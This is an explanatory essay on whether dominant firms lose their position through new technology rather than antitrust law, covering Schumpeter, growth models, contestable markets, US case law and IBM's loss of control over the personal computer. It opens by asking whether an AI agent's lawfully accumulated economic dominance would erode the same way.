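# Monopolies ended by new technology rather than by law, and whether an AI agent's dominance would end the same way

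## What does it mean for a monopoly to end without the law?

A monopoly in the strict sense is a market with a single seller. Economists and lawyers usually use the word more broadly, for a firm whose market share is large and secure enough to let it set terms for its customers and suppliers. Such a firm holds a dominant position, and the two terms mean the same thing except where a court has defined "monopoly" differently. Governments have sometimes ended dominant positions by suing the firms that held them. Other positions lost their value because customers moved to a new kind of product, as happened with IBM's mainframe computers and Kodak's film.

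Many economists and judges conclude from such cases that a dominant firm rarely needs breaking up, because a new technology will eventually displace it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process creative destruction, in which new products and methods destroy the value of old ones and of the firms that depend on them. People now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), in particular to software that could gather wealth and influence largely by its own decisions. Whether the reasoning holds for AI depends on how firms lose dominance.

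### Dominance and what protects it

A large market share is the first sign of dominance, but it does not prove it. Suppose one bakery sells 90% of the bread in a town. If anyone with an oven could open next door within a month, the bakery cannot raise its prices far without attracting competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is one of two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, the law against monopolisation and restraint of trade. It summarises the American courts' test as "significant and durable market power", which means a long-term ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. Courts typically do not find it in a firm with less than half the sales of a product in a given area, and some have required far more than half. They also ask whether the position would last, so a leading firm that new competitors could quickly constrain is unlikely to count as a monopolist, even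 if its current share is large.

Barriers to entry are factors that prevent or deter new firms from entering an industry even when the firms already there, the incumbents, earn excess profits, according to a glossary definition reproduced in ESCWA's *Barriers to entry*. An entrant may have to pay for a factory or a research programme, obtain a scarce input that the incumbent controls, or win over customers who find switching a nuisance. Economists disagree about which of these obstacles count as barriers. The OECD's *The evolving concept of market power in the digital economy* (2022), a staff background note, describes a long dispute over whether high fixed costs are a barrier at all, since an entrant with access to capital can pay them too. Some economists would count only costs that the entrant must bear and the incumbent never did. Competition authorities have mostly set that argument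 aside and asked how likely entry is, and how soon.

Network effects are a special kind of barrier. They arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect can be direct, as with a telephone or messaging service, where each new subscriber is one more person to reach. It can also work through a second group. *Some Economic Aspects of Antitrust Analysis in Dynamically Competitive Industries* (Evans and Schmalensee, 2002) describes how this happens with Windows. Software developers write more programs for the operating system with more users, and those programs then attract more users. Windows is a platform, a product on which others build or trade, as are online marketplaces and social networks.

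A platform's lead can grow on its own because users attract advertisers, advertising money pays for improvements, and improvements attract more users. The OECD explains that when this loop is strong enough, the market can "tip" into monopoly because no competitor can match what the leader's user base adds. The loop is weaker when people can use several rival services at once, since they can try an entrant without leaving the incumbent, and when services work with one another, since each then benefits from the others' users. Its strength also depends on when users add value. A messaging app gets most of the benefit of a new user at sign-up, so a rival only needs that person to sign up too, whereas a search engine learns from every query, so its advantage keeps growing. Germany's competition authority has called the effect of networks on competition ambivalent, since a small entrant that catches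 on can use the same loop to grow very fast.

### Competing in a market and competing for it

Two petrol stations on the same road compete on price, each taking a few customers at a time from the other while the product stays the same. Economists call this competition in the market. In competition for the market, a firm tries to bring out a product so much better, or so different, that buyers abandon the existing ones. If it succeeds, it wins most of the trade, at least for a while.

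Evans and Schmalensee argue that this second contest is the important one in industries such as software, drugs and microprocessors. Developing a program is expensive, but copying it is nearly free. In 1998 materials accounted for 52% of revenue across American manufacturing, against about 19% in software. The leader can therefore serve its next customer for almost nothing, and network effects add to its advantage. A slightly better version is not enough for a small rival to displace the leader, but a major innovation could be, and the leader has reason to fear one. On this account, a firm may have a great deal of power in the short run while its position remains contestable, meaning that a rival with a better offer could realistically take it. Evans and Schmalensee wanted judges to count the threat of the next product when measuring a firm's current power. They did not ask for an exemption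 from antitrust law, and accepted that price-fixing or blocking a competitor's distribution generally harms consumers in these industries as in others.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, still holds this view in *Rethinking Antitrust* (2025), where firms in technology-driven industries compete for the market rather than within it. A firm's having won its position in open competition is good evidence that the market was once contested, but much weaker evidence that it will be contested again, or that the firm would then compete on equal terms with everyone else. Competition authorities have tried to assess this by tracking whether a leader's market share changes. A stable share is unexpected where innovation is frequent, and the OECD notes that it may indicate barriers no entrant can overcome. The European Commission and the French authority both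 stressed the stability of Google's share in their decisions on its search business.

### Three ways a dominant position ends

A monopoly ends most visibly when a court or regulator orders the firm to split up, sell part of its business or stop the practices that kept rivals out. In 1982 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, settled a government suit by agreeing to separate its local telephone monopolies from its long-distance and equipment businesses, which faced competition. The U.S. Department of Justice later attributed the structure of the American telecommunications industry partly to that settlement.

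A monopoly can also end when a rival in the same market sells much the same thing at a lower price or with better service. The leader's decline is then visible in its market share, which might fall from 90% to 60% to 30%.

The remaining possibility is that the market itself shrinks because buyers move to something else. The usual measures, such as market share, can completely fail to show this. A firm might have 90% of a market worth 100 a year, in any currency. Other companies then make a substitute, and its sales grow to 400 a year. Some of its buyers used to buy the old product, and the old market falls to 40. The firm still has 90% of that market because no rival has gained share in it.

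| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the old market | 100 | 40 |
| The firm's sales there | 90 | 36 |
| The firm's share of the old market | 90% | 90% |
| Sales of the substitute | 0 | 400 |
| The firm's share of old and new together | 90% | about 8% |

The firm now has 36 of a combined 440, or 8.2%, although its share of the old market is still 90%. Its combined share fell partly because the old market shrank, but mostly because the substitute grew into a larger business in which the firm has no part. If the old market had stayed at 100 while the substitute grew to 400, the firm would have dropped to 90 of 500, or 18%, without losing a customer. If the substitute had only picked up the 60 that the old market lost, the firm would have kept 36% of the total. If the firm had also sold the substitute, 184 of the 400 in new sales would have given it half of the combined market, and 360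 would have left it as dominant as before. So a new technology ends a dominant position only where the incumbent fails to take its position into the new market.

The example also depends on how one defines the market. If the old product and the substitute belong to one market, that market did not shrink, and a group of rivals outsold the leader. In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1956), a case about cellophane wrapping, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the boundary depends on how different the products are in character or use, and on how far buyers will go to substitute one for the other. Under that test, a substitute might be outside the market in its first years, when few people regard it as a replacement, and inside it ten years later. An official who measured only the old market would still report a monopolist with a 90% share.

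That official would be partly right. The buyers who make up the remaining 40 may be the ones who cannot easily switch, perhaps because their equipment or training depends on the old product, and the firm may have as much power over them as it ever had. But it matters less to the wider economy and has lost its power over the buyers who left. This distinction matters when someone cites a fallen monopolist as proof that the problem of dominance solves itself, because the customers who stayed may have waited a long time for relief.

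Law and new technology can both help end a monopoly. When a court order restrains an incumbent just as a new product arrives, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### What American law forbids

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on monopoly, makes it unlawful to "monopolize" any part of trade but doesn't define the word. Courts have read it as a ban on certain conduct rather than on size. *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 U.S. Department of Justice report whose policy conclusions the department withdrew the following year, traces this reading back to the Standard Oil decision of 1911, in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the statute bars monopoly however a firm attains it. Under the modern test, which dates from the Grinnell case of 1966, a firm must have monopoly power and must have acquired or kept it wilfully, rather than through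 a better product, business skill or historical accident.

Justice Antonin Scalia put the point more warmly in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). He wrote that having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is lawful and is "an important element of the free-market system", because the chance to charge those prices, "at least for a short period", encourages firms to take risks. He did not say what follows if the period is long.

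A company can lawfully have a monopoly, but it can break the law by excluding rivals to protect it. The FTC's examples of exclusionary conduct include exclusive supply contracts, selling below cost to drive rivals out, and tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. In the Microsoft case, the court found that the company had a monopoly in operating systems for IBM-compatible personal computers and had illegally maintained it, in part by putting its own web browser into every copy of Windows it sold to computer makers and by making rival browsers technically awkward to use.

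The agencies settle most civil cases of this kind. The Department of Justice does so through a consent decree, a court order that the government and the firm agree on and that limits the firm's conduct without a finding of guilt. The American contribution to the OECD's *Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016) describes the procedure. The department files a complaint with the proposed order, publishes the order's terms and an explanation, and takes public comments for at least 60 days. A judge then approves the order if it falls within the "reaches of the public interest", a deliberately loose standard. The firm gives up its right to further proceedings and is bound by the terms, normally for ten years. It avoids a trial and gains some protection in private suits. Under the statute printed in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §16*, a decree that a court enters before hearing any testimony does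 not count as prima facie evidence against the firm in those suits.

### The question about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act in the world, for example by buying, selling and contracting. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt describes how a founder might hire nobody and instead use a team of agents to research a market, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors. The research agent could buy data under a contract, and the product agent could negotiate a patent licence. If a supplier failed to deliver, an agent might even try to sue, though the legal obstacles are considerable. Agents have no legal personhood, and Kolt says it is difficult to hold a human founder liable for what they do on their own.

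Suppose that such an agent did its work very well for years and reinvested what it earned. It might come to control great wealth, contracts on which other businesses depended, and the influence that comes with both, without lying, stealing or shutting out a single rival. Under the Grinnell test, growth through a better product or business skill is lawful, so a court would have no conduct to forbid. The agent might not even count as a monopolist. If it had 5% of the sales in each of 50 large markets, its share of each would be far below the half that courts usually look for, and antitrust law has no general rule against being rich or influential.

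Some people think such a position would erode by itself, as they believe the great industrial monopolies did. They expect that other agents would copy whatever worked, or that a better technology would make the first agent's advantages worthless. The example rules out a legal ending, so only a rival or a new product could end the agent's dominance. If these people are right, governments can safely wait, and a law against successful agents would mostly deter people from building useful ones. If they are wrong, waiting could lead to lock-in, where ordinary competition or politics can no longer undo a position of power, and a legislature that changed its mind then would be too late.

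## Why did Schumpeter think dominance would not last?

Much of the confidence that dominant positions wear away by themselves goes back to Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950), an Austrian economist who taught at Harvard from 1932. He made the case in chapters VII and VIII of *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1942). The historian Thomas McCraw writes in *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition* (2012) that the reputation of large firms in America was at its worst around that time, and that Schumpeter felt he had to explain how they worked.

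Many economists then judged a large firm against perfect competition, an imaginary market in which many small sellers offer an identical good and none can influence its price. By that standard, a monopolist sells too little and charges too much. Schumpeter agreed that this follows if the monopolist and the small sellers make the same thing in the same way, but he objected that over any long period they do not. In a passage that McCraw reprints, he measured the prices of goods in a worker's budget in hours of labour instead of dollars. Those prices seemed to have fallen faster since 1899, in the age of big business, than ever before, and the large firms had made the most conspicuous progress.

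### Competition from new products

Schumpeter illustrated how ordinary competition can go wrong with a neighbourhood where several shopkeepers avoid cutting prices. As more shops open, each owner has fewer customers, so they all raise prices to stay in business. He accepted that such cases occur but thought them temporary, because department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets would sooner or later take the trade. A different way of selling would help customers much more than another shop of the same type.

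Schumpeter thought that the competition that counts in capitalism generally comes from new goods, technologies, sources of supply or kinds of organisation. These give the newcomer a decisive advantage in cost or quality, which threatens the older firms' existence rather than a slice of their profits. He compared the difference to that between bombarding a door and forcing it.

A firm may feel this pressure before any rival appears. Schumpeter wrote that such competition "disciplines before it attacks". A manufacturer with no competitor in sight still knows that somebody might invent a substitute, so he improves his product and charges less than he could. Schumpeter claimed that in the long run this would produce something close to competitive behaviour "in many cases, though not in all". In one exception, given in a footnote, the threat of a supermarket does not discipline a small shopkeeper,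 because he cannot match its prices however well he manages his shop. The mechanism therefore works only if the dominant firm sees the threat and can respond to it. Otherwise, customers gain nothing until the newcomer arrives.

It also follows from Schumpeter's view that nobody can judge a monopoly from a single moment. An economy that always wastes some of its capacity may still grow faster than one that never does, if the waste is a condition of the growth. He wanted economists to follow an industry over decades, and thought a fair account of the prices of aluminium, rayon or cars would have to cover about 45 years. This is reasonable advice for a historian but less useful to anyone deciding whether to act against a monopoly, since a monopolist that has overcharged for 20 years could still be less than halfway through the period he wanted to examine.

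### His defence of large firms

Schumpeter compared long-range investment under these conditions to shooting at a target that moves jerkily. A firm will not build an expensive plant for a new product if others can copy the product the next day. Patents, secrecy and long contracts signed in advance reduce this risk, and most economists accepted them. Schumpeter argued that many practices they condemned serve the same purpose. A firm without an effective patent might keep its prices high to recover its costs quickly, or build spare capacity to warn off rivals. He thought such restrictions could help industry expand over time, just as brakes let cars travel faster, though an official who looked only at the present would see nothing but restriction.

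Schumpeter also thought that the occasional very large profit kept investors trying. In the prosperous 1920s, he noted, about half of American corporations made losses, no profit, or too little to have justified the effort if their owners had known in advance. He argued that completely free entry into a new field might mean that nobody entered it, and that the large firm had become the most powerful engine of economic progress.

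Schumpeter thought people were mostly wrong to fear that a dominant firm would suppress an invention that made its own equipment worthless. Money already spent on a machine is gone either way, so a profit-seeking owner compares future earnings with and without the new method. The owner might still wait, because new machines often come in a series and a better one may follow soon. To an outsider, this delay could look like sabotage.

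Schumpeter accepted that an ordinary cartel, in which firms agree on prices without improving their methods, raises prices as the textbooks predict, and he could imagine a system of cartels so complete that it stopped all progress. He wrote that his argument was not "a case against state regulation", only against indiscriminate "trust-busting". Scherer (2005), in *Technological Innovation and Monopolization*, describes antitrust scholars who go further and invoke Schumpeter to argue that the Sherman Act should not apply where a monopoly comes from innovation. McCraw found that the word "antitrust" hardly appears in the roughly 3.5 million words Schumpeter published.

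Schumpeter's claim about how long dominance lasts is also narrower than its reputation suggests. He used "monopolist" for a seller who can exploit its customers without regard to what other firms might do, and he thought such power hardly ever lasts unless the state protects it. Outside public utilities, he wrote, a single seller can keep its position for decades, but only if it "does not behave like a monopolist". His example of healthy competition is the American car industry, where three firms had come to make over 80% of sales. He believed they had to keep improving their cars or new competitors would appear, but he did not predict that they would lose their lead.

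### Innovation as routine work

In chapter XII, Schumpeter predicted that the entrepreneur's role would disappear, which fits badly with the popular version of his theory. He defined the entrepreneur as someone who gets new things done, often against people who refuse to finance or buy them. He thought this role was becoming unnecessary because teams of trained specialists were beginning to produce improvements to order, and customers had grown so used to new products that they no longer resisted them. He compared the entrepreneur to a general, who in Napoleon's time had to be present on the battlefield but was becoming another office worker who was sometimes easy to replace.

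Schumpeter thought the giant bureaucratic firm would eventually drive out small and medium-sized firms, and then the entrepreneur. This was part of his argument that capitalism would undermine itself and give way to socialism. Essential Scholars' *Essential Joseph Schumpeter* (2022) quotes another passage in which he again says that new products come from "within the big units now existing".

If that is right, new technology can keep destroying old products without displacing the firms that sold them, because the leading firm develops the substitutes in its own laboratory. People who cite creative destruction as a reason not to worry about dominance rely on chapter VII and leave out chapter XII.

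*Schumpeter and the Obsolescence of the Entrepreneur* (2003) rejects this prediction and traces it to a confusion in Schumpeter's reasoning. In *Business Cycles* (1939), Schumpeter himself wrote repeatedly of "New Men" who start "New Firms" and so force innovation on everyone else. Theory alone cannot settle whether the next product will come from a newcomer or from the leader, and the answer may differ between industries.

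### What a temporary monopoly is worth

Schumpeter left no equations for this process. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt supplied them in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), and in 2025 they shared half of the Nobel memorial prize in economics for their theory of sustained growth through creative destruction. In their model, whoever invents the best product earns monopoly profits until somebody else invents a better one. The central formula gives the value of holding that position:

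V = p / (r + m)

Here p is the leader's yearly profit, r is the interest rate, and m is the displacement rate, the chance per year that the leader loses its place. An owner who sold the position for V and put the money in the bank would earn rV a year. Keeping the position earns p a year, minus an expected loss of mV, because each year there is a chance m of losing V. At a fair price the two returns are equal, so rV = p − mV, and solving for V gives the formula V = p/(r + m).

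Suppose the leader earns 10 a year, the interest rate is 5% and the displacement rate, m, is 10% a year. The position is worth 10 / 0.15, or about 67. If nobody could displace the leader, it would be worth 10 / 0.05, or 200. The leader's expected tenure is 1/m, or 10 years. If the risk is the same at every moment, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−mt), so the chance of lasting 20 years is e^(−2), or about 13.5%.

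| Displacement rate | Value of the position | Expected tenure | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | no end | 100% |
| 5% | 100 | 20 years | 37% |
| 10% | 67 | 10 years | 13.5% |
| 20% | 40 | 5 years | 2% |

These results depend heavily on m, which economists have to estimate from the record of actual firms. They also assume that the leader's actions don't affect m and that m is constant, so a firm that has led for 20 years is just as vulnerable as one that took the lead yesterday. Aghion and Howitt let m vary with the amount of research that outsiders do. In their model, inventors who expect a lot of research after their own success do less research now, because they expect to lead only briefly.

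The assumption that the leader has no influence over m is harder to accept. Suppose the leader could halve its displacement rate, from 10% to 5%, by giving up 2 of its 10 in yearly profit. Its position would then be worth 8 / 0.10, or 80, instead of 67. The leader would be willing to pay up to 3.33 a year, a third of its profit, for that reduction.

It might give up that profit by charging less, so that fewer rivals find the market attractive. Schumpeter described a monopolist who keeps his position this way, by not behaving like a monopolist. It might also spend the money on improving its product, or on paying distributors not to carry a rival's product. All three have the same effect on V, but customers benefit only from the lower price and the better product.

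### Contestable markets

A later theory also holds that a monopolist may have to behave well, but for a different reason. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set it out in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982). They defined a perfectly contestable market as one where a newcomer can enter with the same technology as the incumbent, sell to the same customers, and leave without losing its investment.

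If the only airline on a route charges more than its costs justify, another airline can move an aircraft onto the route, undercut the fare, and move the aircraft elsewhere when the first airline responds. Knowing this, the first airline keeps its fare down to cost, even though it has the whole market.

The theory depends on cheap entry and exit. A newcomer will hesitate if it has to spend a large sum that it cannot recover on leaving, which economists call a sunk cost, because the incumbent could cut its price as soon as the newcomer had spent the money. Schumpeter's argument does not require entry or exit to be cheap. His newcomer may have to build a steelworks or a railway, and does so because the new product is good enough to justify the expense.

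The two theories even disagree about whether easy entry is desirable. Baumol and his colleagues want the monopolist's excess profit to be close to zero, but in Schumpeter's theory it has to be substantial for a time, because otherwise nobody would pay for the innovation. Someone who says a monopoly is harmless because "anyone can enter" is using Baumol's argument and has to show that entry is cheap. Schumpeter's argument is that something better will come along, and anyone who uses it has to give some reason to expect that soon.

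### How the argument entered antitrust law

Easterbrook (1981), then a law professor at the University of Chicago and later a federal appeals judge, wrote that monopoly power is "self-correcting" in most cases. He argued that high prices attract other firms, whose competition should usually fix the problem before a court could. He turned this argument into advice for judges in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984).

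The advice is based on how little judges know. Firms try many practices and keep the ones that work, often without being able to explain why. Every successful practice injures some rivals, who sue. The judge then sees a failed business and a defendant that cannot explain its practice well, and is tempted to forbid the practice. Suppose 5 of every 100 tying arrangements harm competition and courts get 10% of cases wrong. They will condemn 4.5 of the 5 harmful arrangements and 9.5 of the 95 good ones, so most of the firms that lose in court will have done nothing harmful.

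Easterbrook then argued that judges should prefer to err by tolerating a monopoly than by condemning a useful practice. A wrong condemnation becomes a precedent, so other firms have to abandon the practice and its benefits may disappear for good, whereas a monopoly's high prices eventually bring in competitors. He proposed a series of tests that a plaintiff would have to pass before a full trial, beginning with proof that the defendant has power over prices. He kept the outright ban on plain price-fixing because it produces nothing in return for the higher prices.

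Easterbrook conceded that the long run "may be a long time coming", and he described the main purpose of antitrust as making it come sooner. His footnotes also weaken the contrast between the two mistakes, because they record that the Supreme Court overruled a ten-year-old ban in 1977 and a 37-year-old doctrine in 1984. Bad precedents and monopolies can both last a very long time, but neither is inherently permanent.

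A more serious objection is that the practice the court tolerates may be the one that keeps competitors out. In *"Schumpeterian" Competition and Antitrust Policy in High-Tech Markets*, Katz and Shelanski (2005) accept that courts should take the Schumpeterian criticism seriously, but they point out that exclusionary practices can make entry harder and less profitable for the next innovator. That would stop the process that is supposed to correct the monopoly.

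Suppose that a wrongly tolerated monopoly costs its customers 10 a year. By the formula above, the judge's mistake costs them 67 in present value at a displacement rate of 10%. It costs them 100 if the tolerated practice itself cuts the rate to 5%, and 200 if the practice shuts out newcomers altogether. Easterbrook's argument is therefore strongest for practices that do not affect entry. He also relied on high prices to attract rivals, but high prices may not be enough where network effects are strong.

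The federal appeals court in Washington considered these ideas when Microsoft appealed against the ruling that it had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. Citing Schumpeter's chapter on creative destruction, the D.C. Circuit (2001) summarised his view that in fast-moving markets a firm's entrenchment "may be temporary, because innovation may alter the field altogether". Microsoft said that operating systems were such a market. The judges replied that it made little difference to their task whether this was true, and noted that scholars disagreed about how far the law should change for such industries.

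Microsoft argued that in so dynamic an industry the court should require direct proof of monopoly power rather than infer it from market share, though it did not ask for more lenient rules on conduct. The court refused, and upheld the finding of monopoly power based on a share above 95% and a substantial barrier to entry. Microsoft also pointed to products such as the Netscape browser, which might one day have taken over some of the functions of Windows. The court counted only substitutes that could hold down prices in the reasonably foreseeable future. Schumpeter said that a more distant threat may still worry a monopolist, and Microsoft was worried enough about Netscape to act against it unlawfully.

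The pace of change mattered more when the judges considered the remedy. Six years had passed since the first conduct in dispute, which they called an eternity in the computer industry. By the time a court banned particular practices, innovation might already have made them obsolete, "although by no means harmless", and a break-up would have to restore competition in a market that had since changed. The judges criticised the trial judge for ordering a break-up without first hearing evidence on remedies. In the Google and Meta rulings of 2025, judges again considered how much weight to give new technology.

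## How did IBM lose control of the personal computer?

IBM dominated computing for decades with its mainframes, the large machines that ran big organisations' records and accounts. It noticed the personal computer (PC) early, and in 1981 it released the PC that became the industry standard. It lost control of that standard within about seven years, while its mainframe business was still doing well. This differs from the usual account, often cited by people who expect new technology to deal with monopolies, in which the PC made mainframes obsolete while IBM's managers were not paying attention. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) attributes IBM's loss of control to a conflict inside the company, because the old and new businesses needed IBM's name to stand for different things.

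### IBM before the PC

IBM's strength was in enterprise computing, the systems that large organisations use for finance and operations. In 1964 it introduced the System/360, a family of compatible computers of different sizes. A customer that outgrew one machine could buy a bigger one in the family and keep its programs and data. Every program a customer wrote therefore made it more expensive to leave IBM. The System/360 and its successors brought in more revenue than any other line of computers for over two decades.

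The managers of all IBM's existing computer lines had opposed the project, and senior management overruled them. So IBM had already shown that it could replace its own products when it wanted to. But the new machines were sold to the same kind of customer as the old ones, by the same sales force.

IBM was rarely first with a new technology. It usually let others try an idea, learned from its salespeople whether customers wanted it, and then released a reliable version of its own. Customers trusted this approach so much that "nobody was ever fired for choosing IBM" became a cliché.

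The Corporate Management Committee, a small group of top executives, settled disputes between divisions. This suited mainframes, whose parts all had to work together, but it was slow and gave each division a chance to change the others' products. These drawbacks showed when the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold smaller machines called minicomputers to engineers, seemed likely to go after IBM's business customers with its VAX model. IBM responded with the 4300. The mainframe division insisted that it use some mainframe technology, while the designers gave up full compatibility for newer features. It cost less than a mainframe but more than a VAX. Most buyers chose a competitor's machine, and many IBM managers concluded that the company's way of making decisions had produced a bad product.

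### A separate unit for the PC

The first PCs, in 1975, were for hobbyists. *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan, 2004) describes how the Apple II and computers from various makers that ran the CP/M operating system came to dominate the early market. Then independent programmers wrote VisiCalc, a spreadsheet, and WordStar, a word processor. Office workers, many of them employed by IBM's customers, began to buy PCs to use these programs.

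IBM had a group in Boca Raton, Florida, that followed developments in small computers. Its head, Bill Lowe, took a plan for an IBM PC to the Corporate Management Committee with the support of the chief executive, Frank Cary. The matter was not urgent, since PCs were not yet taking business from mainframes, but they might replace the terminals that IBM sold for use with its large computers. If other firms set the standards for PCs, those firms would get most of the revenue, as had happened with minicomputers.

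Cary made the group an independent unit that reported directly to him. Any other manager who objected to its plans had to travel at once, perhaps the next day, to IBM's headquarters in Armonk, New York, and defend the objection in person before a committee. Nobody brought the committee an objection in the following year.

The unit had less than a year to produce a design, whereas some observers thought IBM's normal process would have taken two or three years just to reach decisions. It saved time by buying existing parts. The processor was Intel's 8088, which was inferior to another chip Intel already sold but worked with existing PC hardware. Outside firms also supplied the memory, disk drives and printers. One of the few important parts IBM designed itself was the ROM-BIOS, the built-in software that links the operating system to the hardware. IBM also published technical details it would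 normally have kept secret, so that other companies could write programs and make accessories for the PC. The industry calls such a machine an open system. The unit sold the PC through the retailers Sears and Computerland as well as IBM's own sales force.

IBM's reputation sometimes made it harder to find partners. The owner of the CP/M operating system feared that IBM would learn his trade secrets, and the owner of the word processor WordStar had plans for a standard of his own. IBM turned to Microsoft, then a company of 32 people, which bought a clone of CP/M from another firm to supply IBM with an operating system. A programmer known as Captain Crunch, notorious for hacking the telephone system, wrote the first word processor for the IBM PC.

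The PC went on sale in August 1981, a few months before the government dropped the antitrust suit it had brought against IBM in 1969. The unit's official forecast was deliberately cautious, at just over 200,000 machines. IBM sold more than 750,000 within two years, according to *The PS/2*, a page of IBM's company history. By 1984 the unit had revenues of over $4 billion, enough to make it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

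IBM's entry into the PC market was itself a case of creative destruction, but by an established firm. Bresnahan recounts that the leading sellers of PCs, operating systems, spreadsheets and word processors all lost their positions within a few years. Those companies were young, and most had won their positions against hard competition. IBM's dominance in one market helped it take the lead in another, because corporate buyers trusted its name and software developers wrote for its machine, expecting it to sell.

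### How the unit lost its independence

As the PC business grew, its failures began to affect other parts of IBM. In 1983 IBM launched the PCjr, a cheaper model for home users. It was still expensive for a home computer, it could not run everything that worked on the regular PC, and people inside and outside the company mocked its small keys. IBM had to write off a large stock of unsold machines. A small company would have been happy with the same sales, and PC companies often released products that failed. But IBM sold mainframes on a promise of reliability, and the mainframe division complained that the failure had damaged the whole company's reputation. Later hard drive problems in another model, the PC/AT, added to the complaints because the PC unit had relied on a single supplier, against IBM's usual rules.

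The second conflict was over commissions. IBM's salespeople had always handled everything a large customer bought from the company. Now the same customer could buy an IBM PC from a retailer, and the salesperson might earn nothing. IBM wrote complicated rules about who could sell to whom and who got the credit, but the PC unit still welcomed sales through any shop, while the sales division thought that a sale without a salesperson meant losing touch with the customer.

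The unit lost its independence in stages. In 1983 IBM renamed it the Entry Systems Division and put two layers of management between its director, Don Estridge, and the chief executive. Estridge began spending several days a week in Armonk, seeking approval for decisions he had once made himself. In January 1985 IBM gave another division control over sales of all its PC products to retail dealers, which officially ended the unit's independence. Estridge soon moved to another job, and in June IBM transferred 200 of the division's senior people from Florida to offices near Armonk.

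The PC division now worked like the rest of IBM. It consulted other divisions before releasing a product, and its machines were reliable but expensive and late. Mainframe customers had put up with this because changing supplier was difficult. PC customers could easily buy a clone, a machine from another manufacturer that ran the same software and often cost less. Compaq, a clone maker, brought out a PC with Intel's new 80386 processor before IBM did. IBM's managers had little warning of trouble, because the PC/AT sold well in 1985 and 1986.

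### The PS/2 and the rival standard

IBM then tried to regain control with a new design, the Personal System/2 (PS/2). Bresnahan and colleagues date it to 1988, but IBM announced it in a press release on 2 April 1987 (IBM, 1987), and the Computer History Museum's *IBM Personal System/2 (PS/2)* also gives 1987. The other manufacturers therefore had more than a year to judge the design before they organised against it.

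The PS/2 connected expansion cards, the circuit boards that give a PC extra functions, through a proprietary design called the Micro Channel. Cards made for earlier PCs did not fit. IBM's mainframe managers liked the design because it would help PCs access data stored on large computers, but few PC buyers needed that yet. IBM also stopped selling the PC/AT, its best-selling model, in the United States to push customers towards the PS/2.

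In the summer of 1988 nine manufacturers, including Compaq and Hewlett-Packard, announced a rival design called EISA. It offered similar improvements and still accepted the old cards, so customers could upgrade without buying from IBM. IBM had also been developing a new operating system, OS/2, with Microsoft, but the partnership broke up and Microsoft's own Windows became the standard.

IBM tried to impose a proprietary standard when customers could still go elsewhere. Microsoft also wanted a standard that it alone controlled, but throughout the 1980s it worked with other firms' machines and programs, and it began to act like the owner of a proprietary standard only after it had won.

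### Diseconomies of scope

Large companies usually benefit from running related businesses together. Coca-Cola uses one brand to sell many drinks, for example, and Unilever sends ice cream and soap through the same distribution channels. Economists call these savings economies of scope. Diseconomies of scope occur when one firm running two businesses does worse than two separate firms would.

According to Bresnahan and colleagues, this can happen when two businesses have to share an asset but need different things from it. If two divisions disagree about how to run a factory, the company can often build a second one, but it cannot create a second credit rating or reputation, because outsiders attach these to the company as a whole. IBM's mainframe customers wanted a supplier that consulted them and made careful, predictable changes. PC buyers wanted new models quickly, and the makers of software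 and accessories wanted an open design that IBM would not later close. IBM could organise its PC unit like a start-up, but the unit still shared IBM's name and reputation with the mainframe business.

An invented example can put numbers on the cost. Suppose a company's reputation can range from 0, for slow and careful, to 10, for fast and open. Its mainframe business earns 100 a year at 0 and 3 less for each step above 0. Its PC business earns 40 a year at 10 and 1 less for each step below 10.

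| Reputation | Mainframe profit | PC profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm at 0 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| One firm at 5 | 85 | 35 | 120 |
| One firm at 10 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Two separate firms | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The single firm does best with a reputation of 0, which is what the mainframe managers want, and would do worse by compromising at 5. Even at 0, it earns 10 less than two separate firms would. This difference is the diseconomy of scope. The single firm's PC business earns 30, while an independent competitor with the ideal reputation earns 40 and has more to spend on better machines or lower prices.

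IBM's name also had advantages, especially at first. If it brought in extra PC sales worth 15 a year, the single firm would earn 145, more than the two separate firms. Once buyers trusted the clones, the name would bring in less, but the loss of 10 would remain. This fits what happened at IBM, where the PC unit gained a great deal from belonging to the company in 1981 and suffered from it a few years later.

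The example assumes that the managers know all these figures. IBM's managers learned about the conflict only as the PC business grew, and each division had a reason to exaggerate its own case. Economists who study organisations have found that a company generally cannot write contracts that make every division head care only about the whole firm's profits. Some conflict therefore remains however well the company is organised, and managers spend time arguing over the shared asset.

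Selling the PC business would have ended the conflict, since a separate company could have built its own reputation. Instead, IBM let the older business decide how to use the reputation they shared. The divisions agreed to make PCs work closely with mainframes, which was the wrong strategy for the PC market. Bresnahan and colleagues found no evidence of a plan to destroy the PC division.

### Other explanations

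IBM's managers studied every PC on the market, saw the opportunity before most office workers had a PC, and built a business unit that knew how to compete. Stupidity and inattention are therefore the easiest explanations to reject for IBM's loss of control.

Fear of cannibalisation, where a new product takes sales from an old one, probably did not hold IBM back in 1980, because PCs and mainframes were not yet competing for the same work. Economists often use this fear to explain why dominant firms are slow to innovate. Even the dispute over commissions was mostly about who got the money from a PC sale and did not involve any loss of mainframe sales.

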